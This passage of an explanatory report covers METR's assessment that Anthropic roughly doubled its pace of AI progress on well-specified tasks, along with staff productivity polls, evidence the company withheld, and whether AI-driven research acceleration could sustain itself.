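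METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae, METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The benchmark estimate of 1.9 times depends on the method of analysis, and Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across the alternatives METR tried.

On an index where steady progress means exponential growth in the time horizon, a doubled rate of progress means the horizon's doubling time has halved. This is faster than exponential growth, but only on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. Other laboratories have not reported a similar change. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only about 1.2 times Epoch AI's long-run trend of 14.

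METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace did double, AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace, and without its help Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace.

Employees gave far higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

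Even if the employees were right, the company would not become 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

If AI speeds up 55% of the company's work (*s* = 55%), the company works twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would work only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45% would take as long as before. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. In this simple model, very uneven progress across skills limits how much the fastest-improving skills can speed up the work as a whole.

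### What Anthropic withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders must therefore rely on METR's judgement, and METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

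METR found that Anthropic had publicly understated how much AI was accelerating its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

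Anthropic's September statement that it had found no sustained doubling does not fit the theory that laboratories always exaggerate their progress. It is weaker evidence of candour than it first appears, though, because a company has reasons to report that it remains below its own safety thresholds, even if investors might reward a higher figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's assessment that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

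### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that this loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest version, each improvement leads to another that is *r* times as large, so the total is 1/(1 − *r*) times the first. The loop sustains itself only if *r* reaches 1. On that estimate, *r* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop adds 11% to 25% to the progress people make themselves.

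Naam wrote this in September, when he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence that AI's contribution is larger than he described, at least at one company and on well-specified tasks. They don't show that the loop can sustain itself, since a doubled pace could be a one-time increase. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be wrong too.

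The loop also depends on skills that these records measure badly, such as choosing what to investigate. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of its agents' output. Its researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pre-training researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still credited people with every idea.
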